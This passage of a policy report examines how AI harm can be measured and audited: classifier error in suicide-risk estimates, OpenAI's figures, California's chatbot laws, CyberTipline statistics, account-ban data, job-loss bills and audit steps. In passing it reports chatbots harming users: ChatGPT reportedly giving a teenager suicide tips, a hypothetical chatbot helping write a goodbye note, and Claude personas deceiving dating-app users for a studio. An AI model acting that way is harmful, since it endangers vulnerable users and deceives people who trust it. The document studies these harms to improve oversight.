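Suppose the company has slightly overestimated its classifier's specificity, which is really 99.85%. The same flags then imply a prevalence of about 0.094%, or roughly 940 people instead of 1,500. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity changes the estimate by more than a third. With a specificity of 99.7%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, a sign that the company measured its error rates on the wrong data.

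The company would have to label a great many conversations to measure specificity this precisely. If reviewers read the conversations of 10,000 users who show no sign, they should find about 10 false alarms at a specificity of 99.9% and about 15 at 99.85%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Checking the flagged users takes much less work. Of 1,000 flagged users, reviewers would confirm about 575 in the first case and 362 in the second, which is a clear difference. A law should therefore at least require the company to publish the share of flags that reviewers confirmed.

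That check doesn't reveal the cases the classifier missed. In the table, 150 of them are spread among nearly a million unflagged users, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain one or two. Reviewers would do better to focus on users the classifier almost flagged and take a smaller random sample of the rest.

This makes raw figures from different companies nearly useless for comparison. Suppose a second chatbot has a classifier that finds only half the users at risk but almost never flags anyone else, with a specificity of 99.99%. If 0.3% of this chatbot's users show the sign, the classifier will flag 0.16% of them. The second chatbot would look safer than the first even though its rate of suicidal users is twice as high.

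A fair comparison between companies needs common labels and published error rates. A regulator could have clinicians write and label several thousand conversations in the main languages and require every company to run its classifier on them. It would have to keep part of the set secret so that companies couldn't train on the answers. The results would show whether the companies use the same definition and how many clear cases each one misses. They would not establish each classifier's false-alarm rate in actual use, because that depends on what a chatbot's ordinary users talk about. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag the many questions about *Romeo and Juliet* that a homework app receives, or a coding assistant's questions from users about how to kill a child process. Each company therefore has to measure false alarms on its own conversations, and an auditor has to retest the classifier.

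### OpenAI's estimates

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three warning signs in ChatGPT. They appeared in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, an announcement about an update to its GPT-5 model.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thinking | 0.15% | 0.05% |
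| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people. The three groups overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them would count some people more than once.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of conversation and how the model should respond. It reviewed the definitions with outside experts, and more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the wider project. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, is meant to separate ordinary use from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

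The row on suicide uses a different definition for each figure. The share of users covers only *explicit* indicators of possible suicidal *planning or intent*, while the share of messages also covers *implicit* indicators and suicidal *thoughts*. A reader therefore can't compare the two shares or use them to work out how many such messages a typical at-risk user sends.

OpenAI called the numbers an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and that small differences in measurement matter a great deal for such rare events. In a footnote it compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

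OpenAI did not publish the numbers needed to judge how serious the problem is. Its announcement gives no error range, sensitivity, specificity or sample size, and no breakdown by age, country or language. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it corrected the figures for classifier error. If 0.15% is a raw flag rate, a classifier with a specificity of 99.85% could have produced it even if no users were suicidal, though that is very unlikely for a service of this size. The figure could also be too low. If the classifier found only half of the real cases and raised few false alarms, the true share would be close to 0.3%. An auditor could not sign an opinion on the figure without the missing information.

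OpenAI also estimated that, in recent use, the update had made replies that fell short of its standards 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness and about suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. It did not state how common such replies had been before, so a 65% drop could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 150,000 people at risk each needed one good reply in a week, 10,500 of them would get a bad one at a rate of 7%, and 525 at a rate of 0.35%.

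The test results don't fill this gap. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading found that the new model met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases in which its models were not yet giving ideal responses, so the error rates don't represent normal use. The results therefore don't show that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply.

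Even the experts often disagreed about what a good reply is. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Two reviewers gave the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. The difficulty of the cases probably explains some of the disagreement. Still, a company that relied on one reviewer could get a noticeably different figure by hiring another, so a law should require several reviewers for each conversation and a published rate of agreement.

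No law required OpenAI to publish these estimates, and it is free to change its definitions or stop publishing them. It has warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A reporting law could require a company that changes its method to apply both the old and new methods to the same quarter's conversations, so that companies can improve their methods and readers can still follow the trend.

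### Warning signs and the harm a chatbot does

OpenAI's figures are estimates of how many users showed a sign of distress, whatever its source. Readers can easily mistake them for a count of the people ChatGPT has harmed. A man who tells a chatbot that he wants to die may have felt that way for years, and the conversation may have helped him.

Suppose one chatbot attracts many lonely people, and 0.3% of its users show signs of suicidal intent. It gives a dangerous reply to only 1% of those users. People use another chatbot mostly for spreadsheets, and only 0.05% of its users show such signs, but it gives a dangerous reply to 20% of them. Per million users, the first chatbot gives dangerous replies to 30 people and the second to 100. Ranking the chatbots by the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent would wrongly make the first look more harmful, and would encourage its developer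 to drive distressed people away.

A report on self-harm should therefore give at least the share of users who show signs of self-harm and the share of those users who received a reply that a clinician would call dangerous. The company has much more control over the second figure, which is also the better basis for comparing models.

Neither metric shows whether anyone was hurt afterwards. A company can partly find out by giving a new model to a random group of users first and comparing them with other users. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in warning signs is probably due to the model. With a million users in each group, and 0.15% of them showing warning signs each week, a relative difference of more than about 7% would be unlikely to be chance. Companies often run such tests to see whether a new feature increases use. A law could require them to report what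 the same tests show about distress, though it should not let a company keep giving people a model that it has reason to think is dangerous.

Emotional reliance is a partial exception, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But a widower who talks to it every evening may have nobody else to talk to. Whether the habit harms him depends on what he would otherwise have done, which can't be determined from the conversations alone.

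### Crisis referrals under California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to report a yearly figure on suicide. It defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for customer service or technical help, but it seems to include general chatbots like ChatGPT. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*, the law took effect on 1 January 2026, but the reporting duty starts on 1 July 2027.

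From then on, each company must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times in the previous calendar year it referred a user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. It must also describe its procedures for dealing with suicidal users. The office will post the data online.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. A company whose chatbot failed to recognize any suicidal users would report zero, the same as a company whose chatbot had no suicidal users. If a chatbot gave the hotline number to everyone who used a phrase like "dying of boredom", the company might report millions. The count also comes without the number of users, just as the federal crash reports come without mileage. The law makes this problem worse by limiting the report to the listed items. A company could publish its number of users separately, but the office can't require it in this report.

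The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the report has no place for the results. Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* also notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

According to a legislative analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, required companies to report how many times they had detected suicidal thoughts in users and how many times the chatbot itself had brought up the subject. It also required regular independent audits, with a public summary. The count of times the chatbot brought up suicide would have been the most useful figure in the report, since it concerned the chatbot's own behavior. The final law includes neither count, and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, confirms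 that Assembly amendments removed the audits.

Other states have copied the weak figure. Oregon's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BillSponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026). The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* describes a yearly report, due by 31 December, on the number of crisis referrals and the company's procedures. Oregon and Washington have companies publish this information online instead of sending it to a state agency, according to *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a note by the law firm Miller Nash. This saves the public a step, but leaves no official responsible for noticing when a figure makes no sense.

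California enacted SB 1119, or Adam's Law, in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill. The text on the bill-tracking page *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) leaves the SB 243 report unchanged but adds several duties for companies whose chatbots children use. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and summarize its test results for each type of harm. Larger companies must have a child safety audit by January 2029 and every two years after that.

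These duties will produce better evidence of how companies test their chatbots, but they still won't show how often children come to harm in actual use. The auditor must report whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, but does not have to check harm figures. One provision could help a later reporting law. A company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years when it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, or when it has warned a parent of an imminent threat. Investigators could use these records to find warning signs that the company's classifier missed.

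### What the CyberTipline counts

US companies have been reporting child sexual abuse material for much longer. Federal law requires them to report suspected material to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it, and since 2024 they must also report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run the tipline since 1998 and passes reports to the police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

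The system leads to arrests and rescues, but its totals are a poor guide to how much abuse is taking place. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC believes this was largely because the law had begun to require them. Five companies sent more than 75% of the reports from industry, which may reflect their size or how hard they search as much as what happens on their services. The number of files is also a poor measure of the number of victims, since fewer than half of the 29.4 million images companies sent were unique. Images of one child, who was abused many years ago, have appeared more than 1.4 million times.

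Many reports also contain too little information to act on. In more than 10% of industry reports in 2025, NCMEC could not tell where the offense had occurred. It names 12 companies that had this problem in more than half their reports, including Amazon AI Services, X.AI and Character Technologies, though it adds that Amazon and X.AI improved in early 2026. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* also found that many platforms submit low-quality reports.

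Police officers then have to choose among reports that look alike. Lawfare describes an officer with two reports of people who each posted a single, decades-old image. Investigating such reports rarely turns up anything more, but occasionally the person is currently abusing a child, and the officer can't tell which reports those are. According to Techdirt, estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%.

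Part of the cause is that platforms could be fined for knowing about illegal images and not reporting them, so they report borderline ones too. Shelby Grossman, one of the Stanford researchers who interviewed 66 people involved with the tipline, gave this explanation in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024). Fines for failing to report suicidal users could have the same effect on AI companies.

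The CyberTipline form has a checkbox labeled "Generative AI", and in the first half of 2025 companies ticked it on 485,000 reports, up from 67,000 in the whole of 2024. Amazon sent 380,000 of these. The *New York Times* reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied the tipline, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for matches with a database of known abuse images of real children. Amazon had deliberately set the scan to accept loose matches, so many of the files were probably not abuse material. At least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports from those six months had nothing to do with AI-generated images.

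Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon, which could have explained its reports in a few sentences, and NCMEC, which had known for at least a year that companies ticked the box for different reasons. Amazon, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, says that it told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on, and that it used a separate channel to keep them apart from its other reports. That is a reasonable defense against the charge of hiding the problem, but the separate channel did not keep the reports out of the national total.

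The full-year figures for 2025 vary widely with the definition. NCMEC's tipline received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI. Excluding Amazon's 1.1 million, more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC counts just over 7,000 reports of users who actually generated or possessed it. A politician could cite any of these three numbers as the scale of the problem, though the largest is about 200 times the smallest.

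A form for AI harm should therefore have separate fields for what the user asked for, what the system produced, how the company detected it and whether a person checked the result. A company that scanned its training data would then report in a different category from one whose chatbot had made an illegal image. Collecting some figures twice would also help. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) tests the quality of transparency data by comparing repeated disclosures that should give the same figure. If a company's count of its reports differs from the regulator's, one of them has made a mistake or they are using different definitions.

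A law on AI harm would have to make the important fields of the reporting form compulsory, because a better form won't be enough if companies can leave it mostly blank. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernizing its system to allow clearer reports, but that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its digital fingerprint.

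## Measuring harm to society beyond the users

When a criminal uses a chatbot to commit fraud, the developer may see the request, but the victim's loss appears in records the developer doesn't hold. In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using its model, Claude, to run more than 20 dating apps. The apps claimed that every profile belonged to a real person, but about three in four were Claude personas. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins after using up a quota. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange, because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app.

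Anthropic could count the personas and the messages, but its report gives no figure for the money people lost. App stores, payment companies and the victims' banks hold that information. The victims couldn't have complained to Anthropic, because they didn't know they were talking to Claude. Sampling conversations works fairly well for detecting warning signs in users, but it would not have measured this harm.

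### Use, enforcement and outcomes

A company or government can publish three kinds of figure about harm of this sort:

- A use figure gives the amount or share of activity of a certain type, such as the share of conversations in which people write marketing emails. The developer can estimate it from a sample. It shows what people do with the system, but not whether anyone is worse off.
- An enforcement figure gives the number of times the company acted, for example by banning an account. The company knows this number exactly, but like a social network's count of removed posts, it depends partly on how hard the company looks.
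- An outcome figure gives the damage, such as dollars stolen or jobs lost. Banks, police forces, employers and statistical agencies have these data, but they usually can't tell whether AI played any part.

OpenAI said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This ratio compares how often people use ChatGPT for each purpose, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. A man who pastes in a suspicious text message protects only himself, while a criminal can send one well-written script to 50,000 people. The ratio is probably also too favorable, because people who are worried about a scam say so and scammers hide what they are doing. For example, a classifier would probably have counted the dating studio's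 messages as companionship.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

Developers publish case studies of criminal misuse. Anthropic (2025) describes a romance scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and a service that created synthetic identities. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Such cases help other companies recognize the same methods, but they can't show whether fraud is rising. Anthropic writes that its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found, which "aren't typical misuse". A report may therefore contain twice as many cases only because the investigators had more time.

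Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that criminals may use several AI models. The dating studio used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human employees, and an image model for the profile pictures. If all three developers reported the same 25,000 victims, a regulator adding up the reports would count 75,000. To prevent this, developers would need to give each operation a shared reference number.

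Ban totals look more like statistics. Anthropic (2026) reports how many accounts it banned in the first half of 2026, and its updates of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 give the earlier figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
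| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The almost eightfold rise in bans between the last two periods doesn't mean that fraud rose as much. The totals include people who broke the terms of service in other ways or used Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One operator can also hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic reports that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. Banning accounts can therefore lead to more bans. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which suggests that Anthropic had begun to ban people on weaker evidence, although more lenient reviewers would have the same effect.

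A total for fraud alone would still depend on both how much fraud there is and how much of it the company detects. Suppose criminals hold 10,000 accounts with a chatbot company, which finds and bans 20% of them, or 2,000. Six months later criminals hold only 8,000 accounts, but a better classifier finds half of them, and the company bans 4,000. Bans have doubled while fraud has fallen by a fifth. Bans can also fall while fraud rises. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) warn that a duty to report misuse may give companies a reason to detect less of it.

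A regulator can learn more from figures on the severity of misuse than from totals. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

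That is a worrying rise, and it fits the report's other finding that attackers now use AI more in the later stages of an attack. But the 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to assess. The share would also have risen if its investigators had just become better at finding skilled attackers.

Police records could help to estimate roughly how many criminals a company misses, which can't be worked out from its ban total alone. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Say that a developer has banned 2,000 fraud gangs in a year. Police seize the computers of 50 gangs that used its chatbot, and find that the developer had already banned 20 of them. The developer seems to catch about 40%, so roughly 5,000 gangs used the chatbot that year. The true number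 is probably higher, because careless criminals are easier for both the police and the developer to catch.

For large operations, a developer could also report how many people the criminals reached, how long the operation ran, and whether the developer or an outsider discovered it. Others could then supply figures for the losses. In the dating case, Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities under which the studio had published its apps. Apple and Google could add up what people had paid for coins, except any payments the apps had diverted to outside processors. A consumer protection agency could search its complaints for the apps' names.

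### Elections and public information

The DSA's list of risks to assess includes elections and public debate. A useful estimate of how many people receive wrong information about voting would be easy to obtain. Researchers can ask a chatbot several hundred standard questions about polling dates, places and identity rules, and count the errors, but they don't know how many real voters ask such questions. If the developer reported that 300,000 people in a country had asked them in the month before an election, and 2% of the test answers were wrong, about 6,000 people probably received a wrong answer.

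It would be unwise to try to find out how many of the 6,000 failed to vote. Some election authorities record who has voted, but linking those records to private conversations with a chatbot would do more damage to public trust than the estimate is worth.

Harm from covert political campaigns is harder to measure, since a campaign can produce thousands of posts that hardly anyone reads. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. One group generated comments and images blaming AI data centers for rising electricity bills, and the other generated comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations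 by how far they spread. Category One operations stay on one platform and don't spread beyond their own accounts.

OpenAI had to judge this from the outside because the social network X holds the figures on how many people saw the posts. A harm report should give the number of posts and the size of the audience separately, and name the company that measured each. OpenAI also chose which operations to describe, and these two concerned its own interests. One attacked the data centers OpenAI depends on, and accounts connected with the other spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data. The operations may well be typical, but the cases a company chooses to describe don't reliably show which campaigns reach the most voters.

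A chatbot can also weaken the press even when its answers are accurate. If it summarizes a newspaper's article well enough, the reader has no reason to visit the newspaper, which loses advertising and subscription income. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the DSA names media pluralism as a risk to assess, and conclude that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. OpenAI could report how often answers about the news contain links and how often people follow them, and publishers could compare these figures with their own visitor records.

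Vetted researchers can request such data under Article 40 of the DSA. They apply to a national regulator, which requests the data from the company if it approves the application. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the adequacy of the company's safeguards. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets.

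AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is already using this route with Google. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it is investigating whether AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, take clicks away from news sites. Once OpenAI's duties begin, a researcher could try to get the same data about ChatGPT: the number of questions about news each week, the links it showed and the clicks each publisher received. None of these figures would identify a user, so OpenAI would have little reason to refuse on privacy grounds. Getting the conversations themselves would be far harder.

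Researchers without this approval will gain one new source, an archive of the advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI has announced that it will sell these advertisements across Europe, and the DSA will require it to publish the archive.

Article 40 can't replace regular reports, because a researcher chooses one question, may wait months for the data and usually publishes one study, which can't show a trend. But these studies would be a good way to find out which figures are worth requiring every quarter.

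### Counting jobs lost to AI

Most American proposals to measure job loss put the duty on employers. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would apply to companies listed on the stock market, federal agencies and some large private companies. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would tell the Department of Labor how many people they had:

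- laid off, where the reason was "substantially due" to AI taking over their work;
- hired because of AI;
- decided not to replace because of AI, counted by position;
- begun to retrain, or helped to retrain, because of AI.

The department would publish a summary of the data within 60 days of the end of the quarter. The bill provides for no outside audit or penalty. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Three members of the House introduced a version in that chamber in June 2026, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford.

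The phrase "substantially due" is the weak point. A bank might close a call center with 400 workers after a bad year, just as it installs a chatbot. One manager could honestly attribute all 400 layoffs to AI and another none of them. Kertai (2025), in *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion*, argues that criteria this vague would produce inconsistent and largely meaningless data. In *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills, the research organization GovAI also asks whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting that sales are down, and Horsford himself accuses companies of using AI as "cover" for layoffs. A company that fears bad publicity would understate AI's role.

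The bill could also miss the most likely form of job loss. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the data on young workers in exposed fields are "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The bill counts positions that an employer decides not to fill only if someone held them during the previous quarter. A law firm that used to create 20 junior posts every autumn and now creates none would not have to report the change.

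Palagashvili added that some of the slowdown in hiring may have begun before the release of the main generative AI models. If so, interest rates or falling demand may explain part of it, and an employer can't easily tell how much. A manager knows that the company hired 30 people instead of 50, but not how many it would have hired without AI.

Other bills share some of these problems. New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report yearly on AI and hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August the sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The AI Workforce PREPARE Act in the US Senate would require employers to disclose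 whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It would also add questions about AI to federal surveys. The survey questions are more promising because a statistical agency can ask every business the same thing, whether or not it has laid anyone off.

### What usage data can add

Developers have better information than employers about how people use AI at work. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, matches conversations to work tasks in a US government database of occupations. It can show, for example, that people use Claude often for programming and rarely for plumbing. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* praises the Index as an example that other companies should follow.

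Anthropic does this without having staff read the conversations. A model summarizes each one and leaves out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a short description of each group. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, so that nobody can pick out one person. This works well for common tasks but is unsuitable for rare harms, because a group of three conversations about forging invoices would be too small for analysts to see.

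The Index measures how people use AI, but not how that use affects jobs. A conversation in which Claude writes a press release looks much the same whether the user is a student, a publicist saving an hour of work, or a manager who has dismissed a publicist. Manning (2025) therefore recommends looking for signs of automation in business use and in high-volume use of the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. A company that sends 200,000 customer complaints a day to a model has probably changed how it staffs its complaints department.

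### Linking usage to public records

Instead of making one company estimate the whole harm, a law could divide the work. Developers would report usage in a standard form, and a public body would link it to records of what happened. Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect figures such as the amount of AI processing by industry and region, and combine them with economic statistics. They cite a precedent in Britain, where payment companies already send combined data to the Office for National Statistics and a 2017 law lets the office require businesses to answer its surveys.

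For jobs in customer support, an American version could work as follows:

1. Each developer or cloud company that sells access to a model reports how much processing every large business customer bought in the quarter, for what general type of task, and the customer's tax number. The seller is responsible for these figures, and an auditor can compare them with its invoices.
2. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds up the reports for each customer, which may buy from several developers, and links the total to the wage records that employers already file. The bureau is responsible for correct matches and for secrecy.
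3. Economists at the bureau compare businesses that began to use AI heavily with similar businesses that did not.
4. The bureau publishes an estimate for the industry, with an error range and its method, and names no company.

For example, the heavy users might employ 200,000 support workers before they adopt AI and 180,000 a year later, a fall of 10%, while similar businesses that make little use of AI go from 300,000 to 282,000, a fall of 6%. If the heavy users would also have cut 6% of these jobs without AI, then AI accounts for the other four percentage points, or 8,000 jobs. Under the Hawley–Warner bill, the same employers might report any number from zero to 20,000.

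The comparison could still mislead. If the heavy users had been shrinking two points a year faster than the others before they adopted AI, the estimate would drop to 4,000. If businesses without AI lost customers to cheaper rivals that used it, AI caused some of their decline too, and 8,000 would be too low. The bureau can check for the first problem with records from earlier years, but it can't fully solve the second, so it should give its estimate as a range.

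The data would also have gaps. The bureau couldn't tell support workers from accountants unless the wage records included each worker's occupation, a change that Palagashvili recommends. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would look like one that doesn't use AI. So would a business that dismisses its support staff and hires an outside firm whose chatbot does the work. Surveys could find many of these cases, and Palagashvili also suggests linking businesses' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages. For customers whose contracts require the developer to store none of their text, the developer could report the amount of processing but not the type of task.

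Developers will rightly object to answering for figures on outcomes they can't observe. OpenAI doesn't know how many support workers a bank would have employed without ChatGPT, and if a law made it sign such an estimate, its lawyers would choose the lowest figure they could defend. But the objection doesn't apply to the amount of processing OpenAI sold the bank, because OpenAI needs that figure for billing.

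Companies can more reasonably object that publishing usage by industry or region could show competitors where there is unmet demand, a risk Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Statistical agencies routinely handle this problem by publishing totals and withholding any figure that would reveal one company's business.

Even so, the public may blame a developer for an estimate it had no part in producing. Carmakers are in a similar position, since police forces and road-safety agencies count the deaths in their cars. A carmaker that thinks the count is unfair can challenge the method, and a developer could challenge the bureau's estimate in the same way.

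## How an auditor checks a harm report

A developer that reports how often its chatbot harms people has a reason to keep the figure low. An auditor can check the figure if the law provides access to the conversations. The assurance an audit provides depends on what the law requires the auditor to check, because lawmakers use "audit" for three different jobs.

### Three jobs called auditing

- An attestation is a signed opinion on whether a company's figures are right under defined criteria.
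- A compliance audit is a check of whether the company did what the law or its own published policy requires.
- An adequacy assessment is a judgement of whether the company's safeguards are good enough, whatever its policy requires.

Suppose a company's policy is that its chatbot must give a hotline number to every user who shows signs of suicidal intent. The company reports that 12% of these users also received a reply that a clinician would call dangerous. An auditor recounts and gets 12%, so the company passes the attestation. The chatbot gave the hotline number every time, so the company passes the compliance audit too. But in some conversations the chatbot gave the number and then helped the user write a goodbye note, so any sensible assessor would judge the safeguards inadequate.

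A safer company could fail the compliance audit but pass the adequacy assessment, for example if its managers skipped a safety meeting that the policy required but its chatbot gave dangerous replies to only 0.5% of these users.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly compliance audit from 2028, and section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would require a similar one. The auditor's report has nearly the same contents under both:

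- whether the company has "substantially complied", a phrase that neither text defines;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
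- the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The federal auditor would check only whether the company followed its own safety framework. The Illinois auditor must check compliance with all of Section 10 of the act, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Illinois audit is therefore a little closer to an attestation, because the auditor has to compare some of the company's claims with the facts. But the duty to report safety incidents is in Section 15, which the audit doesn't cover, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported them all.

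Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would add an adequacy assessment for the very large developers. The independent verification organization would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organization would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. If the organization later learned something that undermined a favorable finding, it would have seven days to report it.

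The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which measurement alone can't settle. An adequacy assessment for societal harm would be equally hard, because someone would have to decide what rate of dangerous replies to suicidal users is low enough. Legislators can require an attestation without deciding this, so a reporting law could reasonably start with an attestation.

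### Checking one figure

Suppose a company reports that users showed signs of suicidal intent in 0.15% of its 10 million conversations last quarter, or 15,000 conversations. An auditor could check the figure in seven steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on the criteria: what counts as a sign, what counts as a conversation, and which users and dates the figure covers. If the law already defines these, there is little to discuss. Otherwise the auditor will probably have to use the company's own definitions.
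2. The auditor traces the figure back to the logs, from the published number through the company's calculations to the stored conversations, and repeats the calculations with separate software. Meta (2022) does something similar internally, computing its content moderation figures at least twice and comparing the results.
3. The auditor tests whether the logs are complete. It compares the number of conversations with server traffic or billing records. It also opens test accounts, holds several hundred conversations by text and voice in various languages, and looks for each one in the logs. If the 40 voice conversations aren't there, the company has probably left out everyone else's too.
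4. Clinicians who work for the auditor re-label a random sample of the conversations that the company's reviewers labeled, without seeing the original labels.
5. The auditor estimates afresh how often the company's classifier raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases. It then repeats the correction for these errors.
6. The auditor looks for changed definitions. If the company stopped counting users who wish they were dead but have no plan, the figure could fall from 0.2% to 0.15% with no change in the users. The auditor can detect this by comparing the instructions to reviewers from both quarters and applying the old ones to the new sample.
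7. The auditor signs an opinion. It can conclude that the figure is fairly stated, that it is fairly stated except for a named problem, or that it is wrong. If the company withheld the evidence, the auditor can decline to give an opinion and explain why.

An auditor who started from the published figure would probably pay too little attention to whether the logs are complete. Tracing the figure back to the logs can reveal a false entry, but not a conversation that was never logged.

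### How large an error matters

An auditor can't promise that a figure is exactly right, so an audit needs a rule about which errors matter. Accountants call an error material if it could change what a reader decides. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for DSA audits, makes auditors state their materiality threshold in the report, in words or in numbers.

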